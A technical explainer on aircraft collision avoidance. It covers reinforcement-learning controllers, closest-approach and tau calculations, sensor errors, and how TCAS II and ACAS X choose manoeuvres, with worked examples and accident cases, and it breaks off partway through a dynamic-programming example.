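# Reinforcement learning for aircraft collision avoidance: closest-approach features, partial observations and evidence of safety

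## What must a collision-avoidance controller decide, and how is its safety measured?

An aircraft collision avoidance system detects nearby traffic, works out whether a collision is coming and picks a manoeuvre to prevent it. On an airliner, the system gives the pilots instructions, but on an aircraft with nobody on board, software must also fly the manoeuvre. For some experimental drones and air taxis, researchers use a policy, usually a neural network, instead of a set of written rules. The policy learns by trial and error in simulation which action to take in each traffic situation, a method called reinforcement learning. Many of these policies receive two predictions about each nearby aircraft, which are how far away it will be at the closest point of approach (CPA) and how soon that point will come. The CPA is the moment when two aircraft will be nearest each other if both fly straight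 on. The aircraft under control is called the ownship, and any other aircraft it may have to avoid is called an intruder.

### Three layers of protection

Collision avoidance is a last resort. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides protection against collisions into strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance.

Strategic measures mostly take effect before departure, through route design and flight scheduling. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Separation provision, or tactical separation, keeps airborne aircraft at least a set distance apart. Air traffic controllers do most of this today, typically minutes ahead, and pilots do the rest by looking out of the window. Collision avoidance takes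 over when separation has failed. Katz and colleagues say it acts mainly in the final minute. The systems on airliners order a manoeuvre 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, according to the FAA's *ACAS Safety Letter*.

All three layers failed over Washington on January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided and 67 people died. The helicopter's route ran close to the approach path for the jet's runway. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the helicopter crew reported the jet in sight about two minutes before impact, and the controller let them keep clear of it by eye. About 20 seconds before impact, an automatic alert sounded in the tower. The controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but a 0.8-second press of a microphone key in the helicopter blocked the words. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA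 Final Report*, the jet's avoidance system worked as designed but ordered no manoeuvre because it does not issue such orders at low altitude, and the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting.

Researchers have built learned controllers for both tactical separation and collision avoidance. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) treats the two as one field of application. Most of the drone work concerns separation. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026), Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues trained a policy that adjusts the speed of delivery drones on fixed routes. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) describes a system that plans a horizontal detour as a series of waypoints. Its developers demonstrated the system on a full-size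 Cessna Caravan. For collision avoidance itself, Katz and colleagues call deep reinforcement learning "often brittle" and say it needs careful tuning.

*Wireless communication for safe UAVs* (2019) notes that "tactical deconfliction" can cover both separation and collision avoidance. The difference matters for safety claims because ICAO does not let separation provision rely on collision avoidance to reach its required level of safety.

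### Where the traffic picture comes from

A controller can only avoid aircraft that it has data about. The oldest source on airliners is the transponder, a radio that replies when another aircraft or a ground radar interrogates it. The reply carries the altitude, in rounded steps, and the delay before it arrives gives the distance. Direction is harder to determine, and Katz and colleagues describe bearing estimates as prone to errors that persist over time. Gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder at all.

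With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), each aircraft regularly transmits its own position, taken from satellite navigation (GNSS, such as GPS). These reports are more precise than a range and bearing measured from transponder replies, but they are reliable only if the sender's equipment works and its position is correct. Certified systems therefore check an ADS-B report against a transponder reply before using it for avoidance. According to AvBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*, the helicopter's ADS-B transmitter was not working in the Washington collision, and the jet had no ADS-B receiver.

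Small drones broadcast Remote ID instead, a short-range message that ordinary phones can pick up. It contains an identifier, the drone's position and velocity, the location of the control station, an emergency status and a time stamp. Vinogradov, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation*, object that it leaves out the drone's size and the accuracy of its position, so a receiver cannot tell how much room to leave. Drone traffic also lacks the radar that cross-checks airliner positions. When GPS is inaccurate in a street between tall buildings, the ownship's position and its neighbours' broadcasts can all be wrong at once.

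The ownship needs its own sensors to detect aircraft that transmit nothing. Radar measures distance directly but performs worse in heavy rain, and cameras perform worse in haze or against the sun (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025, *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*). A single camera mainly provides a direction, so the range must be inferred.

### One encounter, step by step

Suppose two delivery drones are each flying at 20 m/s on routes that cross at right angles. One drone, the ownship, receives a Remote ID message, and its tracking software places the other, the intruder, 360 m from the crossing. The ownship is 300 m from the crossing. If neither changes speed, they will be closest in 16.5 seconds, 42 m apart. If the required separation is 100 m, the ownship has to act.

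Suppose the ownship can only change its speed, by 2.57 m/s each second, as in the work of Zongo and colleagues. One step of braking cuts the predicted miss distance from 42 m to 10 m, because the ownship loses its lead at the crossing. Two steps of acceleration raise the distance to 93 m, and three raise it to 112 m, which is enough. But if the intruder runs the same software and also accelerates three times, the ownship gains no lead and the drones still pass 42 m apart. The right action now therefore depends on the ownship's later actions and on what the intruder does.

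Such a problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). Its *state* is everything relevant about the present, here the positions, headings and speeds of both drones. Its *actions* are to slow down, hold speed or speed up. A *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action, including the effects of wind and the intruder's behaviour. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Zongo and colleagues subtract points when an intruder is too close and when the ownship changes speed.

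A policy maps states to actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the next step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The choice of γ matters more than it may seem. At γ = 0.9 a penalty 16 steps away counts for less than a fifth of its face value, while at γ = 0.99 it keeps about 85%. A policy trained with the lower value has much less reason to act early.

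In reinforcement learning, the computer starts with a poor policy, flies many simulated encounters, and adjusts the network so that actions which led to higher totals become more likely. Nobody has to write down the transition probabilities, since the simulator supplies examples of them. ACAS X, the newer of the two certified systems for airliners, also rests on an MDP, but its designers wrote down the probabilities and computed the best action for each cell of a grid of states. A learned policy depends on its simulator, and Chen, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, warn that it may give wrong advice when traffic is denser than in training.

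So far we have assumed that the ownship has access to the true state. Zongo and colleagues cite urban GPS errors of 10 to 60 m. If both reported positions are wrong by 60 m along the route, with the ownship's too far forward and the intruder's too far back, the predicted miss distance becomes 127 m. The data then no longer show a conflict, although the drones are still on course to pass 42 m apart.

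A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) allows for this by separating the true state from the *observation*, the numbers that the controller receives. In principle, the controller should keep a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible true states given all measurements so far, and choose the action that is best on average over that distribution. Even a modest probability of a 42 m pass could justify accelerating. Many learned policies instead treat the latest observation as the true state. During training, the reward can still be computed from the true positions, which are available in the simulator.

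### What counts as a failure

ICAO defines a conflict as a situation in which the required separation may be compromised, so a conflict is a prediction. A loss of separation occurs when the aircraft actually come closer than the required distance, which varies with the setting. Drones and other aircraft that must detect and avoid traffic automatically are usually required to remain "well clear", and the limits are generous. In *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025), aircraft are no longer well clear when three conditions hold at once: the projected horizontal miss distance is 4,000 ft or less, the time to closest approach is about 35 seconds or less, and the vertical separation is 450 ft or less.

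A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a much closer encounter, which for crewed aircraft means passing within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Vinogradov and colleagues trace these figures to an American study group of 1969, which used pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses. They doubt that the figures suit drones with a wingspan of a metre or less, and drone studies have used other definitions. For instance, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, count every pass within 100 m as an NMAC.

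| Event | Limits | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of well clear, en-route traffic | 4,000 ft (1,219 m) projected miss, about 35 s, 450 ft vertically | *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* |
| Loss of well clear, air taxis | 500 m horizontally | Chen and colleagues |
| NMAC, crewed aircraft | 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically | Katz and colleagues |
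| NMAC, air taxis | 150 m horizontally | Chen and colleagues |
| NMAC, small drones | 100 m horizontally | Zongo and Wei |
| "Small NMAC" between drones, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory proposal | about 15 m horizontally | Vinogradov and colleagues |

NMAC counts from different studies are therefore not comparable. Two drones that pass 90 m apart count as an NMAC under Zongo and Wei's 100 m limit but not under the 15 m limit. Zongo and Wei also use 100 m as the required separation, so in their study a loss of separation and an NMAC are the same event. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) uses "NMAC" differently, for voluntary pilot reports graded by how dangerous the incident was.

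The share of NMACs that are collisions also varies. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate of fewer than one in ten for NMACs between crewed aircraft. Chen and colleagues, who count a pass within 10 m as a collision, found about one in 200 in simulated air-taxi traffic.

To judge an avoidance system, regulators and researchers mostly use the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) ÷ P(NMAC without it)

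A risk ratio of 1 means no benefit and 0 means perfect protection. The drone standard ASTM F3442 requires 0.30 or lower against crewed aircraft that do not transmit ADS-B, according to *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023). Chen and colleagues, however, report a "risk ratio" with the unprotected case in the numerator, so higher is better. They also multiply their collision estimates by 0.005 to account for the expected help from ACAS X, which makes the estimates 200 times lower than the learned separation policy achieved by itself. ICAO's rule excludes this kind of credit.

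The risk ratio also doesn't measure how dangerous the traffic was to begin with. Wing and colleagues leave open whether automated separation should meet a relative standard such as this or an absolute one, such as a maximum number of NMACs per flight hour.

### The cost of avoiding too much

Safety figures mean little without a measure of how the system affected traffic, since a drone that never takes off has no NMACs. In a cockpit, the main drawback is unnecessary alerts, which distract pilots and make them distrust later ones. Chen and colleagues count the speed changes that their controller orders and the delay that flights build up in the air, since every manoeuvre uses energy and adds to workload. They also found that speed changes shift the times at which aircraft reach later junctions, which upsets the schedule meant to keep those junctions uncrowded. A detour can also lead into a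 conflict with a third aircraft. Designers therefore include a penalty for manoeuvring in the reward. It must be large enough to prevent constant manoeuvring, but not so large that the policy waits too long.

### How rare collisions are

Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transports now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours worldwide. With some 75 million hours flown a year, that is one every eight or nine years. US general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft, has about one per 4 million hours, a rate 160 times higher. *Safety Spotlight*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, reports eight collisions a year in about 25 million hours, which gives a similar rate of one per 3 million.

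Collision rates this low are impractical to prove directly. To show with 95% confidence that a new system is no worse than one collision per 650 million hours, its operators would need nearly 2 billion hours without a collision, about 26 years of flying by the world's entire jet fleet. Researchers therefore use simulations to count NMACs, which are more frequent than collisions. Even so, Katz and colleagues point out that if one encounter in a billion ends in an NMAC, a plain simulation has to run through billions of encounters to measure the rate.

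## How are the distance and time to closest approach computed, and when do they mislead?

Both predictions come from two vectors: r, the intruder's position minus the ownship's, and v, the intruder's velocity minus the ownship's. Seen from the ownship, the intruder moves along a straight line at velocity v, and the closest approach is the point on that line nearest to the ownship. After t seconds the intruder is at r + vt, so the squared distance between the two aircraft is

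|r + vt|² = |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|²

The dot product r·v adds the product of the east components to the product of the north components. It is negative while the aircraft are getting closer. The expression as a whole is a parabola in t, and its lowest point lies where the slope, 2(r·v) + 2t|v|², equals zero. This gives

t_CPA = −(r·v) / |v|²

d_CPA = |r + v t_CPA|

Suppose the ownship flies north at 13 m/s, and an intruder 400 m to the east and 300 m to the north flies west at 13 m/s. With east written first, r = (400, 300) and v = (−13, 0) − (0, 13) = (−13, −13). Then r·v = −9,100 and |v|² = 338, so t_CPA is 26.9 s. At that time, the intruder is 50 m east and 50 m south of the ownship, so d_CPA is 70.7 m. If the required separation is 100 m, this is a conflict.

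Papers use different sign conventions when calculating the time to closest approach, t_CPA. *Conflict Prioritization with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cuppen) includes a minus sign in the formula. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) doesn't need one because it subtracts the intruder's velocity from the ownship's. A program that mixes the two conventions will treat approaching aircraft as departing ones.

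The breach of separation starts before the closest approach. For a required separation R, it starts at

t_in = t_CPA − √(R² − d_CPA²) / |v|

which is 23.1 s in the example. The drones then stay within 100 m of each other until 30.8 s. Rahman and colleagues declare a conflict only if d_CPA is below R and t_in is below a look-ahead time, which they set to 15 s. With that setting, the ownship in the example would not react for another 8 seconds.

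### Receding aircraft, matched speeds and altitude

A negative t_CPA means that the closest approach has already happened. Ten seconds after the drones in the example pass each other, the formulas give a t_CPA of −10 s and a d_CPA of 70.7 m, although the drones are 197 m apart and separating. A program that checks only d_CPA would still report a conflict. The usual fix is to set a negative t_CPA to zero, which makes d_CPA the current distance. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this and also caps t_CPA at the end of the prediction horizon.

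If both aircraft have the same velocity, |v|² is zero and the formula divides by zero. Mei and colleagues add 0.00001 to the denominator, which correctly gives a time of zero and the current distance. This doesn't help when the velocities are nearly equal, because measurement noise can easily change the result. For two drones flying side by side, 60 m apart, a measured relative velocity of 0.1 m/s inwards gives a predicted collision in 600 seconds, while 0.1 m/s outwards means the closest approach has already passed.

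A look-ahead time limit would discard the first of these predictions even though the drones are very close. In *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues therefore search for conflicts within a 500 m radius instead. They accept that this may initially miss a very fast intruder outside the radius.

Altitude needs separate treatment because the vertical limits are much smaller than the horizontal ones. A single three-dimensional distance is the same for an aircraft 50 m above the ownship as for one 50 m beside it. Groot and colleagues therefore calculate when the intruder is within the horizontal limit and when it is within the vertical limit of 7.62 m (25 ft), and report a conflict only if the two intervals overlap. Suppose the intruder in the example starts 60 m above the ownship and descends at 2 m/s. It is within the vertical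 limit from 26.2 to 33.8 s, which overlaps with the horizontal breach from 23.1 to 30.8 s. At 4 m/s it is within the vertical limit from 13.1 to 16.9 s, before the horizontal breach begins, so there is no conflict.

### Tau: range divided by closing speed

TCAS II, the older of the two certified systems for airliners, judges urgency by a simpler quantity called tau, the range divided by the closing speed. Its advantage is that it needs no bearing, which TCAS II measures poorly. In the example the range is 500 m and the closing speed 18.2 m/s, so tau is 27.5 s, close to the t_CPA of 26.9 s. The exact relation is

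tau = t_CPA / (1 − d_CPA²/|r|²)

On a collision course, tau (the range divided by the closing speed) equals the time to closest approach. Otherwise tau overestimates it, and the error grows near closest approach because the closing speed falls towards zero but the range does not. In the example, tau never drops below 7.7 s, and it is 15.8 s one second before the drones are closest.

Tau also does not directly measure the miss distance. Its lowest value during a straight-line encounter is 2d_CPA/|v|, so a system that alerts at 30 s will react to any intruder that passes within the distance covered in 15 s at the relative speed, which is 4.5 km at 300 m/s. Burgess, Altman and Wood (1994), in *TCAS*, reported that unnecessary alerts of this kind occurred regularly, typically at high relative speeds. MITRE's patent *Horizontal miss distance filter system for suppressing false resolution alerts*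 (1996) describes a filter that suppresses the alert if the projected miss distance is large enough, unless it detects that either aircraft is manoeuvring, which makes the projection unreliable.

At low closing speeds tau has the opposite fault. Take two aircraft 1,300 m apart on nearly parallel tracks, closing at 5 m/s. Tau is 260 s, but if one aircraft accelerated towards the other at a third of g, they could meet in 27 s. Kuchar (2006), in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*, gives protection against an acceleration of this size as the reason for *modified tau*:

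modified tau = (|r|² − D²) / (|r| × closing speed)

Modified tau is zero whenever the range is D or less. With D = 4,000 ft (1,219 m), it is 31 s in this case. The 35-second limit in the definition of "well clear" also applies to modified tau.

Wu, Bageshwar and Euteneuer (2017), in *An Alternative Time Metric to Modified Tau*, point out that modified tau can rank intruders in the wrong order because it isn't the time to any physical event. In one of their examples, three intruders are on course to enter a circle of 4,000 ft around the ownship. The one that will enter first, in 75 s, has the highest modified tau, 104 s. They propose using the time until the intruder enters a protected zone, much like t_in above, or t_CPA if the intruder will miss the zone.

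Kuchar describes slow-closing cases in which modified tau is more than 20 s shorter than the time to collision under the assumed acceleration. The system may then compare altitudes at the wrong moment and send the aircraft the wrong way. An exact formula resolved many of these cases in simulation, but it slightly worsened the overall risk ratio against aircraft without an avoidance system, and Kuchar did not recommend the change.

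### How measurement errors affect the prediction

In the worked example, a small error in the intruder's reported heading is enough to hide the conflict. The table shows the predicted miss distance for several reported headings when the true heading is due west.

| Reported heading of the intruder | d_CPA predicted 26.9 s ahead | d_CPA predicted 10 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10° north of west | 27 m | 54 m |
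| 5° north of west | 49 m | 63 m |
| due west (correct) | 71 m | 71 m |
| 5° south of west | 92 m | 79 m |
| 10° south of west | 114 m | 86 m |

With 26.9 s to closest approach, a heading error of just under 7° to the south pushes the predicted miss distance past 100 m. With 10 s left, even a 10° error does not, because the prediction multiplies the velocity error by the time remaining. A 5° heading error makes the intruder's estimated velocity wrong by 1.1 m/s. Over 26.9 s this amounts to 30 m, of which about 22 m lies across the relative path and changes the miss distance. The error in d_CPA is roughly t_CPA times the part of the velocity error that is perpendicular to v.

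A position error has the same effect on the predicted miss distance as the closest approach nears. If the intruder's reported position is 30 m too far to the south-east, the predicted miss distance is 101 m whether the closest approach is 27 s or 5 s away. The same error towards the south-west, along the relative path, leaves the predicted miss distance unchanged and shifts the predicted time by 1.6 s.

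For satellite-based reports, Wu and colleagues combine the two effects as

σ_d² ≈ σ_p² + (|r| σ_v / |v|)²

where σ_d, σ_p and σ_v are the standard deviations of the miss distance, position and speed. The ratio |r|/|v| is roughly the time to closest approach. Rahman and colleagues take their accuracy figures from ADS-L, a simplified relative of ADS-B proposed for European drones, and choose 30 m for position and 1 m/s for velocity. At that accuracy the two terms are equal about 30 s before closest approach. After that, position is the bigger problem.

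Predicted times are least reliable when aircraft close slowly, since an error of 1 m/s is about 6% of a closing speed of 18 m/s but 50% of a closing speed of 2 m/s. Wu and colleagues simulated 972 encounters with realistic sensor models and counted how often the predicted time went up from one update to the next when it should have gone down. These reversals were most common at the lowest relative speed they tested, 100 knots. The time to the protected zone, which depends on direction as well as range, reversed 50% more often than modified tau, and its average error was 33% larger. Adding a buffer around the zone, matched to the sensor errors, reduced these differences to 14% and 5%.

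### When an aircraft turns

The prediction can be wrong even with perfect measurements, because aircraft do not always fly straight. If the intruder in the worked example turns north at a waypoint halfway to the crossing, it will never come closer than 224 m, and the predicted conflict is a false alarm.

A planned turn can also create a conflict that the formulas cannot predict. If both drones fly north at 13 m/s, with the intruder 200 m to the east and 200 m ahead, the relative velocity is zero and the predicted miss distance is 283 m. If the intruder then turns west at a street corner, d_CPA is zero and t_CPA is 15.4 s as soon as it is on its new heading.

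The prediction also becomes wrong if the intruder manoeuvres to avoid a collision. In the worked example, d_CPA rises to 112 m if the intruder slows to 11 m/s. If the ownship slows by the same amount, however, it cancels this gain, as with the two accelerating delivery drones described earlier.

Recomputing the prediction every second partly fixes this, because each calculation uses the latest velocities, but it can't recover warning time already lost. In the street-corner case, the ownship detects the conflict within about a second of the turn and still has nearly 10 s before the drones are within 100 m of each other. If the intruder had been only 100 m to the east and 100 m ahead, the ownship would have had about 2 s. Rahman and colleagues mention a traffic rule that would help, under which an aircraft that is not in conflict may not change its velocity in a way that creates a conflict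 within the look-ahead time.

### Measured rates of missed conflicts

Rahman and colleagues measured how often noise makes the straight-line test miss a real conflict. They simulated pairs of drones with a required separation of 50 m and drew 10,000 random errors for each geometry. When the breach was exactly 15 s away, the look-ahead limit, a single check detected on average 46.6% of conflicts under position errors and 48.3% under velocity errors. These rates are less worrying than they seem, because when the true entry time is exactly at the limit, about half of the noisy estimates will fall beyond it.

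Repeating the check makes a missed conflict much less likely. For a conflict that only just qualifies, with a true miss distance of 45 m, each check misses it about 28% of the time. The probability that every check fails before the breach was 0.319% with a look-ahead of 5 s, 0.089% with 6 s and 0.025% with 7 s, because each extra second adds one more check.

These numbers are probably too optimistic. Rahman and colleagues convert "95% of positions within 30 m" to a standard deviation of 6.1 m in each direction, but for a circular normal distribution it should be 12.2 m. With that value, a single check would miss about 39% of the time, and the failure rate at 7 s would be around 0.2%, eight times higher. The calculation also treats the errors in successive seconds as independent. A satellite signal reflected off a building can shift a position in the same direction for many seconds, so if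 one check fails, the next is likely to fail too. If the error never changed, repeating the check would not help, and the failure rate would stay at 28% or 39%.

False alarms depend more on the airspace than on the sensors. According to *Intent-Based CD&R*, conflict detection that assumes straight-line flight works well where drones can fly freely but produces many false alarms where they have to follow streets.

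### Using the planned route

Alternatively, each aircraft could broadcast where it intends to go. *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* notes that current detect-and-avoid standards for remotely piloted aircraft do not use such data.

*The Benefits of Using Intent Information in Tactical Conflict Resolution* (Badea, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2024) compared the straight-line method with two other prediction methods for 100 to 600 drones flying above the one-way streets of central Vienna, with a required separation of 32 m. The intent-based method used the routes that other drones broadcast. The worst-case method did not use these routes and considered every street that an intruder could turn into.

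In calm air, the intent-based and worst-case methods led to clearly fewer losses of separation than the straight-line method, and the gap widened as traffic grew. These two methods performed about equally, so most of the benefit came from knowing the street map. At the highest traffic level, they lengthened flights by about 30 s, or 5%. In strong wind, however, the straight-line method had the fewest losses of separation. Wind changed the drones' speeds from street to street, which made the other methods' estimates of which drone would reach a crossing first less accurate. The straight-line method recalculated from the latest speeds.

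The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because the methods also avoided conflicts differently. Drones using the straight-line method adjusted their speed, while those using the other two could stop before a crossing. Some of the advantage in calm air may therefore come from stopping.

A broadcast route also becomes invalid as soon as the aircraft leaves it to avoid another, which is when other aircraft most need an accurate prediction of its path. This is a good reason to keep the straight-line check alongside the planned route. *The Effect of Intent on Conflict Detection and Resolution* found that using both improved safety in dense drone traffic. Badea and colleagues also kept straight-line detection as a backup in their other two methods.

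### Predicting a probability

Other methods still assume straight-line flight but, instead of a single miss distance, compute the probability that the intruder enters a protected volume. Rahman and colleagues describe methods of this kind that treat the relative position as normally distributed.

In the worked example, if the intruder's reported heading is 10° south of west, the predicted miss distance is 114 m and the ordinary test finds no conflict. But if heading errors have a standard deviation of 5°, the miss distance is uncertain by about 21 m, and the probability that it is really below 100 m is about 26%, which a controller could reasonably act on.

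The accuracy of the result depends on the assumed error distribution, and someone still has to choose the probability at which to act. A low threshold brings back the false alarms. A model of sensor noise also doesn't account for a turn at the next corner unless it includes the possible turns. Rahman and colleagues prefer to keep the simple test and compensate for errors with a larger protected zone or a longer look-ahead time.

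Neither d_CPA nor t_CPA accounts for what the ownship can do. A pass at 70 m in 10 s may be easy for an agile quadcopter to avoid and impossible for a heavier aircraft. Hart and Okhrin (2022), in *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance*, use a risk measure that includes this. They project 121 combinations of thrust and turning force forward and take the share that ends in a collision as the risk. The calculation still assumes that obstacles move in straight lines, and that the ownship holds one command throughout. Because of the second assumption, it can overstate the danger to a vehicle that can change course again.

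## How do the certified systems turn a predicted closest approach into a manoeuvre?

TCAS II and ACAS X both start from a prediction of when an intruder will be closest. TCAS II then applies written rules to a few straight-line projections. ACAS X looks up the expected penalty for each possible manoeuvre in a table that its designers computed in advance.

### TCAS II step by step

About once a second, TCAS II estimates each intruder's range, closing speed, altitude and vertical speed. It can issue a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the intruder, or a resolution advisory, which specifies how fast to climb or descend. TCAS II never advises a turn, because its bearing measurements are too inaccurate to show whether left or right is safer.

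The system issues a resolution advisory only when modified tau is below a time limit and, in the same second, the two aircraft are either close in altitude or about to reach the same altitude. The limits depend on the ownship's altitude, as this extract from EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) shows. D is the distance used in modified tau, and the last column is the vertical separation the manoeuvre should produce.

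| Ownship altitude | Time limit | D | Altitude difference that counts as close | Separation to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 15 s | 370 m | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 20 s | 650 m | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 25 s | 1,020 m | 600 ft | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 30 s | 1,480 m | 600 ft | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 35 s | 2,040 m | 700 ft | 600 ft |

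Suppose the ownship is at 15,000 ft and climbing at 1,200 ft/min. An intruder 550 ft above it is flying level, and the closest approach is 30 s away. If nothing changes, the ownship will pass 50 ft above the intruder.

TCAS II first chooses whether to climb or descend. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, in each of which the pilot takes 5 s to react and then accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches 1,500 ft/min. The climb would take the ownship 173 ft above the intruder and the descent 949 ft below it, so the system chooses the descent.

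It then selects the weakest downward advisory that gives the required 400 ft of separation. If the ownship levels off, it will pass 425 ft below the intruder, so the pilots hear "level off". If the intruder had been only 500 ft above, levelling off would have given 375 ft, and the pilots would have been told to descend at 1,500 ft/min.

TCAS II repeats the calculation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advisory. If both aircraft have TCAS II, they exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address changes its choice. When there are several intruders, TCAS II works out a separate advisory for each. It issues the strongest advisory if they all point the same way and applies further rules if they conflict.

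### How much TCAS II helps, and how much depends on the pilots

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of collision about 8-fold (a risk ratio of about 0.13) if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold (a risk ratio of about 0.016) if both have it and both crews follow their advisories. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, report a similar risk ratio of 0.02 for two equipped aircraft in simulated European traffic. The ratio rose to 0.23 if one pilot did not respond.

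Pilots often depart from the response that TCAS II uses in its projections. Radar recordings from the Boston area in 2005 and early 2006 showed that only 13% of responses to climb advisories were as fast and as strong as projected. In 63% of cases the pilots went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they went the wrong way. Some of these pilots had probably seen the intruder and judged the manoeuvre unnecessary. Even so, the 62-fold reduction is what the system can achieve with ideal crews, and the benefit in service was probably smaller.

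Delay is a particular problem for uncrewed aircraft with a remote pilot. Kuchar and Drumm describe simulations of TCAS on the Global Hawk, a large military drone. The risk ratio rose sharply once the response took more than 10 to 15 seconds, and with long enough delays TCAS could make a collision more likely than it would be without the system.

### Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tu-154 airliner and a DHL cargo jet, both equipped with TCAS II, collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS II issued an instruction to climb to the same crew and an instruction to descend to the DHL crew. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS II, so both aircraft descended.

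A reversal might have prevented the collision, since the Russian crew was already descending. But only their aircraft, the Tu-154, could start one, because it had the lower transponder address. Its software kept projecting the climb it had ordered, although the aircraft was not climbing, so the predicted separation looked adequate until the last few seconds. Even if the DHL jet had had priority, another rule would have prevented the reversal, because the aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other vertically.

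The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol later estimated that this kind of failure occurred more than 50 times a year in Europe and would lead to a collision about once every four years. The current version of TCAS II, 7.1, compares the aircraft's actual vertical motion with the advisory, and it can reverse the advisory when the aircraft are less than 100 ft apart. Kuchar and Drumm tested the proposed change on encounters in which one crew ignored its advisory. In the cases where the change made a difference, it increased the vertical separation in 92%, prevented an NMAC in 22% and caused one in 2%.

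### Unnecessary alerts

The Boston recordings contain 1,725 resolution advisories in about 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. This was roughly ten times the usual rate around European airports. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) breaks down several years of American advisories by situation. About half involved aircraft flying 500 ft apart vertically under visual rules, which is normal and legal. TCAS II reacts to them because it treats any altitude difference below 600 ft as close (see the table above). Another 12% came from approaches to parallel runways.

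Lowering the 600 ft limit would remove many of these alerts, but it would also affect dangerous encounters. Katz and colleagues say the effect of any such change on risk and alert rates is hard to predict because the rules interact. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, add that the logic is hard to adapt to new kinds of sensor. The FAA began funding a replacement, ACAS X, in 2009.

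### The ACAS X table

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table. Each row stands for one traffic situation and gives a cost for every available advisory, including no advisory. The system finds the current situation in the table, interpolates between neighbouring rows and picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

The designers had to keep the number of variables small, because each one multiplies the size of the table. ACAS X therefore uses separate tables for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres.

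| | Table for climbs and descents | Table for turns |
|---|---|---|
| Motion that the advisory can change | relative altitude, vertical speed of each aircraft | range, bearing, relative heading, speed of each aircraft |
| All other motion | time to loss of horizontal separation | time to loss of vertical separation |
| Memory | previous advisory | previous advisory |

The vertical table can use a single countdown in place of the full horizontal geometry, because climbing or descending hardly affects the time at which the aircraft will come close horizontally. If range, bearing, relative heading and the two speeds each took ten values, there would be 100,000 combinations. A countdown from 40 seconds needs about 40 values, which makes the table 2,500 times smaller. The ACAS X literature calls this countdown τ, but it is closer to t_in, the time until separation is lost, than to the tau of TCAS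 II.

The designers also had to specify how an encounter can change and how heavily to penalise each outcome. In their model, the intruder accelerates at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones, and the pilot's reaction time varies too. An NMAC carries a very large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. The table includes the previous advisory partly because the penalty for a reversal depends on it.

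### Working backwards from the collision

The method for computing the table is called dynamic programming. It starts at the moment of closest approach, where the cost of each situation is known, and works backwards one time step at a time. The cost of taking action a in state s is

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

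In a small example, altitude is divided into cells, and a collision, meaning that both aircraft are in the same cell at time zero, carries a penalty of 100. Each step with a climb or descent order adds a penalty of 6. Without an order, the ownship stays in its cell with probability 0.8 and drifts one cell up or down with probability 0.1 each. With a climb order, it moves up one cell with probability 0.8, and two cells or none with probability 0.1 each. A descent order has the same probabilities downward.

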